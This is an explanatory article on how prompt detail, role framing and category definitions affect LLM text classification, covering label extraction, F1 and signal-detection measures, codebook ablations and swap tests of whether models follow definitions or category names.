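# How Prompt Detail, Role Framing and Category Definitions Change Classification by Large Language Models

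## What goes into a classification prompt, and how does a model turn it into a label?

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, news stories by subject, or social media posts into hateful and harmless. Social scientists have long given this work to human annotators, who follow a codebook, a document that names and defines the categories and gives rules for doubtful cases. Many researchers now use a large language model instead and put their instructions in a prompt, the text they submit to the model.

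A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To produce a reply, the software repeatedly picks a token and appends it to the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, describe how developers first train the network to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. Developers then train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning. Given only a film review, a model without instruction tuning may continue the review, while an instruction-tuned model will usually label the review if asked. Changing the prompt changes the network's input but not its weights.

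A prompt for an instruction-tuned model usually has a system part, which holds standing instructions, and a user part, which holds the particular request. The software places the system part first, and the model processes both as one continuous text. Researchers who classify thousands of items change only the item and keep the rest of the text, called the prompt template, constant.

### A template for promises and empty talk

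Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, work with chat messages from a public goods game, an economic experiment in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. One of their tasks is to sort what players wrote into promises and empty talk. A short template for that task could look like this (the wording is an invention for illustration, not theirs):

| Part | Wording |
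|---|---|
| Role framing | You are a behavioural economist who studies how people talk in group experiments. |
| Task line | Sort the chat message below into one of two categories: promise or empty talk. |
| Category definition | Promise: the writer commits to doing something in the game, in so many words or by clear implication. |
| Category definition | Empty talk: everything else, including greetings, questions and suggestions about what the group ought to do. |
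| Response instruction | Answer with the name of the category and nothing else. |
| Demonstration | Message: "I'm putting in all 10 this round." Category: promise |
| Item | Message: "we should all put in 10, everybody wins" Category: |

Only the message in the last row changes from one request to the next. The identity in the role line is called a persona. The demonstration is a labelled example, which makes this a few-shot prompt; without it, the prompt would be zero-shot. A template with little more than the task and the two labels would be a minimal prompt. The message in the last row is deliberately borderline. Its label under this template should be "empty talk" because the definition of that category covers suggestions to the group, although some people would hear a commitment in the message.

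Prompt templates vary widely in length. Çelebi and Penczynski put the codebook in the system part and the message in the user part. Their longest prompts run to 1,000–1,500 words and include a description of the game and, for tasks about strategic thinking, the underlying theory. *System1-Arena* (2026) uses a system message of only three short sentences, which starts with "You are a classifier" and ends with a request for the label only. The user part then gives the input, the question and the list of options.

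### Reading off the label

There are two common ways to get from the model's output to a category. One is to compare P(label | prompt), the probability of each allowed label given everything in the prompt, and take the highest. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with a sentence about liking Jackie Chan: the prompt ends just before the word for the sentiment, and one checks whether "positive" or "negative" is the likelier next token. Suppose that in the template above, after the last "Category:", the model gives "promise" a probability of 0.06 and "empty" 0.54, with the remaining 0.40 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The label is "empty talk". Dividing each number by their sum gives

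score(promise) = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 0.10.

A score like this lets a researcher choose the decision threshold, which is the score an item needs to count as a promise. With two categories, the usual threshold is 0.5, but a researcher who must avoid missing promises could set it at 0.2.

The other way is to let the model write its answer and then have a program search the text for a category name. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that the text alone provides no score for adjusting the threshold. The label can also vary between runs of the same prompt if the software samples tokens in proportion to their probability, so many experimenters set the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero.

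Using label probabilities also has problems, because labels often take up several tokens, as "empty talk" probably does, and some begin with the same ones. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) gives the example of two banking labels, card_arrived and card_declined, that cannot be told apart by comparing first tokens. To separate them, it arranges the labels as a tree of tokens and calculates the probability of each full path. Replacing every label with a single token is simpler, but *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) reports that this often lowers classification performance.

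A bigger worry is that the model may have been about to write something other than one of the labels. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) found label probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³¹ under minimal prompts, which is one reason such prompts give unstable results. Dividing each label's probability by the sum hides this problem by turning probabilities of 1 and 3 in a billion into 25% and 75%.

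*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which the first token can mislead. If a reply opens with "I believe the answer is A", the most likely first token isn't a label. If it opens with "A possible answer could be C", the first token is read as label A, although the answer given is C. The paper's remedy is to start the model's reply with a phrase such as "The correct option is:" and read the probabilities after that. Across eight open models and 14 question sets, average accuracy rose by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from 33.9% to 72.1% on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, so the first-token reading had evidently missed many questions the model could answer correctly. An earlier comparison, *My Answer is C* (2024), also found that first-token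 probabilities badly misrepresent what instruction-tuned models go on to write.

Parsing goes wrong in more ordinary ways. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) includes a parser that returns the first label on its list found anywhere in the reply, even inside another word. The corrected version looks for an exact match, then for whole words, and accepts variants such as "Sci/Tech". If "promise" came first on the list, either parser would still misread "This is not a promise, it is empty talk". Pecher and colleagues assign a label only if exactly one appears in the text, so their rule would leave that reply unlabelled because it contains two. This avoids a wrong label but loses the item.

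Free-form answers are harder still to score automatically. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) had a person check a sample of automatically scored answers to factual questions and found that the program had marked about 30% of the correct ones as wrong, partly because the models were wordy. This error should be much less common with a short list of labels. Çelebi and Penczynski avoid having to search the text for a label by requiring the answer as JSON, a structured format in which the label sits in a named field.

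The choice of method seems to matter more for some models and tasks than for others. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* found that changing the scoring rule, restricting the output to the allowed labels, or asking the model to state its confidence rarely made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. A 38-point gain for Gemma-2-9B is hard to reconcile with that finding unless some models are much more prone to preambles than others, as the spread in Cappelletti and colleagues' results suggests.

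### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Researchers score a classifier by comparing its labels with reference labels, which normally come from people. Accuracy is the share of items on which the two match, so it measures agreement with annotators, who are sometimes wrong and sometimes disagree with each other. In *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of online hate speech, two lay annotators disagreed on 132 of 1,000 items, and the main comparison excludes those items. Çelebi and Penczynski likewise keep only the messages on which both annotators agreed. Excluding disputed items is a reasonable way to get trustworthy reference labels, but it probably removes many of the hardest cases and makes accuracy look higher than it would be on the full set.

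Accuracy also has a weakness when one category is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are hateful. Prompt A flags 80 of the hateful posts and 90 of the other 900. Prompt B flags 60 of the hateful posts and 27 of the others.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged (of 100) | 80 | 60 |
| Harmless posts flagged (of 900) | 90 | 27 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 93.3% |
| Precision | 47.1% | 69.0% |
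| Recall | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| F1 for "hateful" | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, which is 80 out of 170 for prompt A. Recall is the share of hateful posts that are flagged, which is 80 out of 100. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is closer to the lower of the two. Each category has its own F1. Macro-F1 averages these equally, while weighted F1 weights them by category size, so the 900 harmless posts dominate it.

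The gap in accuracy is 4.3 percentage points (93.3% minus 89.0%), or 4.8% as a relative change, and it helps to check which of the two an author means. A classifier that flagged nothing would be 90.0% accurate, which is better than prompt A.

### Telling categories apart, and where to draw the line

Prompt B scores higher on every combined score in the table because the model flags less of everything with it, hateful or not, and not because the model gets better at recognising hate speech.

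Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates these two things. Imagine that the classifier gives each post an amount of evidence for being hateful. Hateful posts tend to get more than harmless ones, but the two distributions overlap, and the classifier flags whatever lies above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the distributions, in units of their spread, is the sensitivity d′ ("d-prime"). The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint is the criterion c. If H is the share of hateful posts flagged and FA the share of harmless posts flagged, then

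d′ = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)],

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve.

For prompt A, H is 0.80 and FA is 0.10, so d′ = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. For prompt B, H is 0.60 and FA is 0.03, so d′ = 0.25 + 1.88 = 2.13. The two prompts therefore separate hateful from harmless posts equally well. The criterion, however, rises from 0.22 with prompt A to 0.81 with prompt B, and a higher criterion means that the model flags fewer posts. A researcher who had the label probabilities could have got much the same result from prompt A by raising the cut-off, without rewriting the prompt.

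B's lead in accuracy depends on hateful posts being rare. If 500 of the 1,000 posts were hateful and the model flagged the same shares of hateful and harmless posts as before, accuracy would be 85.0% for prompt A and 78.5% for prompt B. The better choice also depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the original sample, B misses 20 more hateful posts than A and wrongly flags 63 fewer harmless ones, so A is preferable if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

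Real models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two models on a test of when to call a software tool. Their accuracies, averaged over the cases that do and do not warrant a call, are 0.65 and 0.64, but one model hardly ever calls the tool and the other calls it on most examples, whether or not it is needed.

Small differences in d′ are unreliable when each value comes from a single pair of rates, for two reasons. First, with only 100 hateful posts, the standard error in the example is about 0.15 for each prompt, so a modest real difference could easily go unnoticed. Second, the formula assumes that the evidence is equally spread out in both groups. Cacioli tested this assumption on three fairly small models answering factual questions, and it failed in every condition. When z(H) is plotted against z(FA) as the threshold moves, equal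 spreads give a line with a slope of 1, but the slopes he found lay between 0.52 and 0.84. At a slope of 0.6, changing only prompt A's threshold to give 27 false alarms would still catch about 69 hateful posts. Prompt B catches 60, so it would be somewhat worse at telling the categories apart.

Precision and recall cannot replace it, because neither counts the harmless items that a classifier correctly leaves unflagged. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), where models look for features of the dialect in conversation, the first prompt produced recall of 0.92–0.99 but precision of 0.49–0.74. A revised prompt raised precision by 0.08 to 0.11, and in both set-ups of one model, Gemini-flash, recall fell by no more than 0.04. This is a clear practical gain, but those figures don't show whether it came from better discrimination or a better-placed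 threshold.

The most direct evidence on what prompts change comes from a related decision, whether to refuse a request. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under system prompts with eight different priorities, each at three levels of clarity. The average criterion was 0.51 with vague wording, 0.44 with explicit conditions, and 0.36 with explicit conditions plus a rule for uncertain cases, so the models refused more as the prompts became clearer. Average d′ did not differ significantly across the three levels (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The prompt's priority did affect d′, but it affected the criterion much more.

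This may not apply directly to labelling. A rule such as refusing whenever in doubt is an instruction about the threshold, so we would expect it to shift the criterion. A category definition can add information about where a category ends, which could plausibly raise d′ as well.

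## How much does a more detailed prompt improve classification?

A category definition can help only if it contains information the model could not infer from the category's name. Çelebi and Penczynski tested how much the different parts of a codebook contribute. They took three codebooks that experimental economists had written for human annotators, separated the kinds of information in each, and compared the labels produced with many combinations of full, shortened and missing parts.

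One codebook covers promises and empty talk in the public goods game, with 1,494 cases to label. The other two cover strategic thinking: annotators read a message in which a player explains a choice to a teammate, and judge how many steps of reasoning about other players it shows. There are 493 such messages from a jury voting game, labeled from level 0 to 3, and 851 from coordination games, labeled from level 0 to 5.

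Few readers would guess what the levels mean in the voting game from a name like "level 2". Çelebi and Penczynski (2025) explain them in *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments*. Each juror sees a ball whose colour points to guilt (red) or innocence (blue) but sometimes misleads, and the jury convicts only if everyone votes to convict. A level-0 player votes at random or for an irrelevant reason, such as liking blue. A level-1 player votes as the ball's colour suggests. A level-2 player expects the others to do that and so always votes to convict, because any of them can still block the conviction. A level-3 player expects the others to vote to convict whatever their ball shows, and so votes as their own ball suggests. Levels 1 and 3 therefore lead to the same vote, and only the reasoning in the message separates them.

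### Taking a codebook apart

Çelebi and Penczynski turned codebooks into prompts by having a language model remove details relevant only to people in a laboratory, such as payment details and software instructions. They kept the rest almost word for word and divided it into four parts: classification instructions (the definitions and the rules for applying them), a description of the experiment, the underlying theory, and worked examples. The promise codebook has no theory part.

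The classification instructions came in two versions, the full text and a short one with 3–11% of the words. For the voting game, the short version is a one-sentence instruction to give a level from 0 to 3. The description and the theory each appeared in full, at about half length, at about a quarter length, or not at all. Using every combination gives 8 prompts for promises and 32 for each strategy task.

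Four models labelled the messages: OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. This labelling and separate tests of role lines, formatting, demonstrations and reasoning took a total of 703,253 requests over two weeks in spring 2026.

In the voting game, the annotators agreed on 93.2% of messages after two rounds of revision, so scoring only undisputed items leaves out about one message in fifteen. Some labels change from run to run even at temperature zero, and a gap of a few points between two prompts can be noise. Çelebi and Penczynski therefore used McNemar's test with a strict cut-off of p < 0.001. The test uses only the items classified correctly under one prompt but not the other, to show whether they favour one prompt more than chance would explain.

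### Large gains on strategic thinking, almost none on promises

The table gives accuracy in per cent for prompts without demonstrations. The first figure in each cell is for the minimal prompt, which has the short instructions but no theory or description. The second is for the full text.

| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 | 49.6 → 81.0 |
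| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 | 52.5 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 | 50.1 → 83.0 | 43.6 → 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 | 53.1 → 70.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 |

GPT 5.4 gained one point on promises and more than 30 on each strategy task. It started very low in the voting game, where 49% of the reference labels are level 1. A program that always answered "level 1" would have done at least as well there as GPT 5.4 did with the minimal prompt.

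The full text also changed which models did best in the voting game. Both small models were ahead of both large ones with the minimal prompt but more than ten points behind with the full text. A researcher who chose a model using the minimal prompt would therefore have picked one that did worse with the full text.

Çelebi and Penczynski attribute the contrast between the tasks to what models have already learned in training. They call classifying promises a recognition-heavy task because promises are common in ordinary writing, so the word alone may be enough for a model to recognise the concept. Levels of strategic thinking are a technical idea from behavioural game theory, which a model has to learn largely from the prompt, so they call that task learning-heavy. The differences in accuracy fit this explanation. The choice of model accounted for 98% of the explained variation on promises,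 while the classification instructions accounted for 58% in the voting game.

GPT 5.4 still got a quarter of the promise cases wrong with the full instructions. The codebook, which Çelebi and Penczynski reproduced in 2025, briefly defines a promise as the writer indicating a course of action or giving the others reason to expect one. Many of its finer rules come with the worked examples, where an offer to put in 200 if everyone agrees counts as a promise but "200 each?" does not. GPT 5.4 reached 88.2% when the prompt included those examples, so the definition alone had probably left out information that mattered.

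Differences in how people produced the reference labels may also have contributed to the gap between the tasks. The annotators of the strategy messages earned money for agreeing with each other, which makes annotators more responsive to fine details in their instructions. The promise annotators had no such incentive. Labels that follow a codebook closely should be easier to reproduce from it, so part of the gap may be unrelated to what the models knew.

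### How definitions, theory and context replace one another

In the voting game, Çelebi and Penczynski found that adding the theory alone to the short instructions helped a good deal. Adding the description of the experiment alone helped slightly at best and sometimes lowered accuracy, but the description became useful when the theory was also included.

Suppose a player writes that the ball was blue and so the team should vote blue. The game description explains the balls, urns and votes, but it doesn't define level 1. The theory defines level 1 as the best response to players who choose at random, and one then needs the description to work out that this means voting for the ball's color.

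The full classification instructions state in advance how a player at each level argues in this particular game. When the prompt included them, adding theory and description helped the two large models little. A researcher with limited time would therefore do better to describe what each category looks like in the texts at hand than to write a long account of the theory behind it. Letting the model reason before answering did not make up for missing instructions either.

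### Surplus text and smaller models

In the voting game, the two small models did best when given full classification instructions and little or no background. Çelebi and Penczynski take this to mean that smaller models use long context less effectively.

They also lengthened the codebooks by 50–275%, once with relevant elaboration and once with irrelevant text of the same length. Neither made a significant difference to GPT 5.4's results. GPT 5.4 also did about as well with the raw codebook, which included payment instructions. Both kinds of added text changed the small models' results, but the effects largely disappeared when the prompt contained examples. Since irrelevant text also had an effect, length itself is probably part of the problem.

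On the strategy tasks, the small models gained between 16 and 26 points from the full codebook, so the paper's introduction overstates the case when it says the full codebook brought smaller models no significant benefit. Adding background to already good definitions did not help them. Model size doesn't reliably predict harm from added detail either, because the largest fall in the table, from 70.5% to 66.2% on promises, was for the 397-billion-parameter model.

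Older results point the same way but are weak. In 2025, Çelebi and Penczynski removed the definitions from the prompts for two promise-classification tasks. GPT-3.5 improved by 3 and 2 points, while GPT-4 lost 12 and 1. Çelebi and Penczynski suggested that the extra detail had confused the weaker model. But GPT-4's 12-point loss was on a set of only 38 messages, so it amounts to four or five messages, and the 1-point loss was on almost 1,500 cases.

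### Political events: fine distinctions gain most

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested more detailed codebooks on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model labeled what one political actor does to another in a news text, choosing from 15 categories. The right label often depends on whether the action has happened yet. For example, an activist who announces a hunger strike against the security forces is threatening them, one who goes on hunger strike is protesting, and one who ends a hunger strike is yielding.

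The first prompt listed only the category names. The second added short definitions and sorted the categories into four groups: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. The third added examples, guidance on promised or halted actions, and rules for categories that are easy to confuse. One rule is that peacekeepers sent to help count as aid, not military mobilisation. Mean macro-F1 on 1,033 examples was 0.457 with the first prompt, 0.574 with the second and 0.633 with the third.

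He and colleagues then grouped the same answers into broader categories and scored them again. With two categories, cooperation and conflict, the score rose only from 0.893 to 0.914. So even with only category names, the models mostly distinguished cooperation from conflict, and their errors were about which kind of cooperation or conflict it was. With the four groups, the score rose from 0.597 to 0.808. Most of that gain had already come with the short definitions, perhaps partly because that prompt includes the group each category belongs to.

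The short definitions raised all four models' scores, by 0.075 to 0.146. Moving from those to the richest version added a smaller gain of 0.031 to 0.082, and for one model, Qwen2.5, the confidence interval extended down to about zero. He and colleagues point out that the richest version adds several things at once, so the experiment can't show whether the examples, the boundary rules or the guidance on timing produced the gain.

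These results also suggest that small models don't always need short prompts. When a program picked out only the parts of the richest codebook that looked relevant to each text, the models scored 0.588, compared with 0.633 when they were given the whole codebook. Nearly all of that codebook explains how to tell the categories apart, which may be why its length did less harm than background about an experiment did.

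Adding step-by-step reasoning to the richest codebook lowered the mean score to 0.477, but other figures in the paper make this result hard to interpret. On a subset of 312 examples, the reasoning prompt gave the right label 64.2% of the time, against 61.9% without reasoning. Some of the discrepancy could arise because the mean score is macro-F1 and the subset figures are accuracy. That can't easily explain why Gemma2 fell from 96.0 to 83.4 (out of 100) on the split between cooperation and conflict. When the same model had to choose directly between those two, it scored 93.5 with reasoning. The reasoning prompt had a different layout, and replies without a readable label counted as errors, which may explain the lower scores. He and colleagues limit the finding to the version they tested.

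The richest prompt still scored 0.19 below ZSP Tree, an older specialised system from 2024 that scored 0.824. That gap is slightly larger than the whole gain from adding the codebook. ZSP Tree's designers rewrote the codebook as short statements, such as one actor having threatened another, and used a model that judges whether a statement follows from the news text. A hand-built decision tree then determines whether the action is past or future and applies the tie-breaking rules. The small prompted models seem not to have reliably followed rules that the tree applies every time. Today's frontier models are much stronger and might close the gap, but He and colleagues did not test any.

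### Psychological constructs: good and bad definitions

A detailed prompt can still be a poor one. In *Improving Alignment Between Human and Machine Codes*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025) looked for three psychological constructs in people's writing. One was gratitude in Reddit posts, where the term's meaning is close to everyday usage. The other two, negative core beliefs and positive meaning making, have definitions from clinical psychology. Negative core beliefs are sweeping negative judgements about oneself, other people or the world. Positive meaning making is reporting some good that came out of a bad experience.

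For each construct, they wrote five versions of the definition and five of the task instruction. To make each of 50 prompts, they drew one of each at random and added a random number of rules about what to include or exclude. They then picked the best and worst prompts on one set of texts and compared the two on another. Testing on new texts matters because the best of 50 prompts on a small sample is partly lucky, and that luck shouldn't carry over. The table shows F1 for the worst and best prompts, without demonstrations.

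| Construct | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | 0.80 and 0.85 | 0.77 and 0.85 |
| Negative core beliefs | 0.52 and 0.70 | 0.40 and 0.68 |
| Positive meaning making | 0.53 and 0.66 | 0.33 and 0.66 |

Some of the worst prompts did barely better than flagging every text, and one did worse. For negative core beliefs, flagging every text would give an F1 of 0.51, while GPT-4 scored 0.52 and Llama 0.40. For meaning making, it would give 0.27, while Llama scored 0.33. The gap between good and bad prompts was much smaller for gratitude, which fits the idea that the models already recognised gratitude but had to learn the other two concepts from the prompt.

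Anglin and colleagues conclude that the definition and the task framing matter most, and examples somewhat less, while personas, step-by-step reasoning and explanations add little. Adding a persona to a bad prompt raised its score by at most 0.10, and the increase was never significant.

This ranking should be read with care because it compares the best and worst of 50 prompts with the best of only three personas, and trying more versions widens the range of results. Each of the 50 prompts also combines a definition, an instruction and a set of rules, and the paper doesn't separate their effects. The five definitions of a construct differ in wording as well as detail, so the results don't establish that longer definitions are better. They do show that prompts that all seem to be reasonable summaries of the same codebook can differ by as much as 0.33 in F1.

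Automatic rewriting raised the score of the worst prompt in all six combinations of construct and model, significantly in five. A language model wrote five variations of a prompt, the best one became the starting point for the next five, and the process ran for five rounds. The best variation came from the last round in only 3 of 12 runs, so the method seems to work more by trying many prompts than by improving them steadily. The final prompts, which combined a good human version, automatic rewriting and examples, reached F1 scores of 0.89 for gratitude, 0.70 for negative core beliefs and 0.76 for meaning making on texts that had not been used to choose them.

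### When detail pays

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares category names with codebooks on three political datasets of different sizes, so its results can be used to check whether detail helps when there are many categories, as the political events might suggest. The scores are weighted F1 on the test sets, first with names only and then with the codebook.

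| Dataset | Categories in the data | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events in the United States | 5 | 0.665 → 0.658 | 0.664 → 0.652 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.449 → 0.548 | 0.591 → 0.704 |
| Policies in party platforms | 49 | 0.394 → 0.404 | 0.443 → 0.485 |

Only the middle row shows a clear gain, so the number of categories can't be the whole explanation. The protest data has category names such as "rally" and "march", which most people would apply much as the codebook does. The categories in the violence data depend partly on who attacked whom and how. They separate assassination from terrorism, for example, and someone who saw only those two names might put the bombing of a politician's car under either.

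The results for party platforms are harder to explain. Half of the items have 17 words or fewer, which may often be too few to apply a definition to. The length of the codebook probably matters as well, at least for the smaller model. The prompts used for the table generally included only the 30 codebook entries most similar to the sentence. On a separate development set, Mistral-7B scored 0.416 with those 30 entries and 0.394 with the category names alone, but only 0.377 with all 49 entries.

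These results suggest that detail helps when a codebook makes distinctions that a reader could not guess from the category names. This is more likely with many categories, because neighbouring ones are easier to confuse, but a few technical categories can be enough, as with the four levels in the voting game. Including the whole codebook carries little risk with a strong model. With a small one, it is safer to start with definitions and boundary rules and to add background only if it improves agreement on a labelled sample.

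All of this assumes a codebook that contains the necessary detail. Çelebi and Penczynski warn that their codebooks are a best case, because the categories come from formal models and players wrote the messages under fixed, known rules. Many codebooks elsewhere in the social sciences have short definitions and overlapping categories. Researchers who use one may first have to write the missing rules.

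## Does the model follow the definitions it is given or the names of the categories?

A detailed codebook can raise accuracy even if the model doesn't apply every definition in it. High accuracy doesn't show whether the model applied the definitions, because the category's name, its definition in the prompt, and the model's prior concept (the idea of the category it has from training) usually lead to the same label. For example, a person would label a march against a new law a protest whether they applied the codebook line by line or had never seen it.

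Whether a model follows a category's definition or its name matters when researchers use a familiar word in their own way. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith (2024) describe how projects that record political events define "protest" differently. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which covers the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them. A model that ignored both definitions would label these rallies the same way under either scheme, so it could mislabel all of them under one of the two. If the rallies made up 5% of the texts, these errors would lower accuracy by at most five points, which is easy to overlook among ordinary errors.

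### How the swap test works

To find out whether a model relies on a category's name or its definition, researchers have to make the two conflict. In a swap test, they keep the wording of every definition but attach each one to another category's name.

He and colleagues give an example from their study of political events, a news text that reads "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree." In the ordinary codebook, the definition of a threat is named THREATEN, so the name and the definition lead to the same answer. In the swapped codebook, that definition is named AID. A model that follows the definitions will answer AID, while a model that goes by the usual meaning of the names will answer THREATEN. In this example, the model answered THREATEN.

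Mishra and colleagues define the test for any set of categories, where category j has a name ℓⱼ and a definition dⱼ. The swapped codebook pairs dⱼ with the name ℓπ(j), where π rearranges the categories so that π(j) ≠ j for every j and no definition keeps its original name. If human annotators put a text in category j, the answer ℓπ(j) counts as following the definition, and ℓⱼ counts as keeping the original label. Any other name from the list counts as "other", and an answer that a program can't match to a name is invalid. Definition adherence is the share of answers that follow the definition.

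Even a model that applied every definition it was given would fall short of 100% adherence, because it would misjudge some texts, as it does with the ordinary codebook. Most of those errors would count as "other".

### The original label usually wins

Mishra and colleagues ran the test on 1,000 documents from each of their three political datasets, with ten rearrangements. The table shows the average results for Mistral-7B as percentages.

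| Dataset | Names to choose from | Followed the definition | Kept the original label | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest events in the United States | 8 | 10.8 | 55.8 | 32.4 | 1.1 |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.9 | 20.9 | 65.3 | 0.9 |
| Policies in party platforms | 49 | 3.2 | 30.3 | 57.9 | 8.6 |

A category name picked at random would match the moved definition 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time on the three datasets, so Mistral-7B's adherence was close to chance on all of them.

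The swapped definitions still seem to have disrupted Mistral-7B's usual choices, though they did not lead it to the new names. With category names alone, the model had a weighted F1 of 0.44 on the violence data. If the swapped definitions had made no difference, it should have kept the original label at roughly that rate, but it did so only 20.9% of the time. F1 and a simple percentage are different measures, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The swapped definitions had less effect on the protest data, where the model had an F1 of 0.65 with names alone and still kept 55.8% of the original labels after the swap.

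Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times as large, did better on two of the three datasets. It followed the moved definition 24.5% of the time on both the protest and the violence data, but never in the 200 sentences from party platforms. It kept the original label in 57.0% of cases on the protest data, 45.0% on the violence data and 49.5% on the party platforms. These figures are rough because the test used only 200 documents per dataset and a single rearrangement. In the same small test, Mistral-7B followed the moved definition 6.0% of the time on the violence data, less than half its average in the larger test.

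Model size alone doesn't explain how often a model follows the definition. The much smaller Llama-3-8B followed it more often than the 70B model on the protest data (28.0%) and on party platforms (7.0%). In all 12 combinations of four models and three datasets, the models followed the original label more often than the definition.

Llama-3.3-70B did better when only assassination and terrorism exchanged definitions than when all twelve definitions were moved. Its weighted F1 was 0.55 against the swapped codebook and 0.71 under the ordinary one. About half of the documents belong to one of those two categories, so a model that ignored the exchange would be right mainly on the other half. It might score about 0.35, or somewhat more if it often confused the two categories anyway. Llama therefore probably followed the exchange in a fair number of cases, while Mistral-7B, which scored 0.26, shows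 no sign of having done so. Moving all twelve definitions at once may understate how well a capable model can handle a single unusual one.

### Fine-tuning teaches the old labels

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on human-labeled texts, separately for each dataset, then repeated the swap test with the same documents and rearrangements.

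With the ordinary codebook, fine-tuning improved the scores in all six combinations of model and dataset. In the swap test, it also raised agreement with the original labels in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Definition adherence fell for both models on the protest data, by 3.9 and 3.0 points, and did not change reliably in three other combinations. It rose only for Llama on party platforms, by 2.0 points, less than the 4.6-point rise in agreement with the original labels.

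This is probably because each definition always appears with the same name in the training examples. The model can reduce its errors by learning which texts go with which name, without using the definitions. Halterman and Keith had recommended similar training, with the codebook included in every example, to make models better at following instructions. That training raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on the violence data from 0.53 to 0.82, but given the swap test, some or most of the gain could have come from learning how the annotators usually label such texts.

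That is not a problem as long as the codebook stays the same. But a team that fine-tunes a model and later changes a definition might keep getting labels based on the old definition. This is an extrapolation, since Mishra and colleagues moved whole definitions between category names and did not test changes to a category's boundaries.

### Neutral names and leftover names

Researchers can also replace the names with neutral codes such as LABEL_1, which removes the information in the name without contradicting the definition. Halterman and Keith tested both neutral codes and swapped names on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the violence codebook. Both changes lowered performance, which they took as evidence that the models relied on the names.

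He and colleagues ran both tests on 312 of their political news texts, using the four small models from their main experiment. The table shows averages across the four models, with accuracy in the first column and weighted F1 in the other two, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

| Prompt | Original names | Neutral codes | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
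| Richest codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Richest codebook with step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |

The models classified texts almost as well with neutral codes as with the original category names, so they could evidently use the definitions. Their performance collapsed with swapped names. A richer codebook didn't help, and reasoning helped only a little.

The collapse is hard to interpret because He and colleagues left some of the old names in the prompt. They swapped the names attached to the definitions but didn't change the general instruction above the codebook, which included rules like "protest to request" = PROTEST. The example answers also kept the old names, and some definitions referred to other categories by their old names. A model that answered PROTEST for a demonstration might therefore have been following this conflicting guidance. He and colleagues acknowledge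 that their test can't distinguish this from the influence of familiar names. The richest codebook had more rules of this kind, which might be why it did slightly worse than the short definitions. With neutral codes, they replaced the old names only in the example answers, so those scores are probably too low, if anything.

The same problem probably affects the larger test by Mishra and colleagues. They moved each codebook entry without changing its text. They took their datasets from Halterman and Keith, whose version of the violence codebook begins the definition of a riot with "A riot is a violent clash". If that definition moves to the name ASSASSINATION, its first few words still contain the old name, which could explain some of the answers that kept the original label. A cleaner swap test would remove every mention of the old names from the definitions, rules and examples.

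One comparison by Mishra and colleagues shows the effect of category names more clearly. They swapped the definitions of two categories and included demonstrations that kept the original labels, then replaced the familiar names with neutral ones. On the protest data, this replacement raised weighted F1 against the swapped codebook from 0.22 to 0.48 for Mistral-7B and from 0.28 to 0.45 for Llama-3.3-70B. On the violence data, each model gained only about 0.03. Familiar names can therefore make a model depart from the definition, but the size of the effect depends on the categories.

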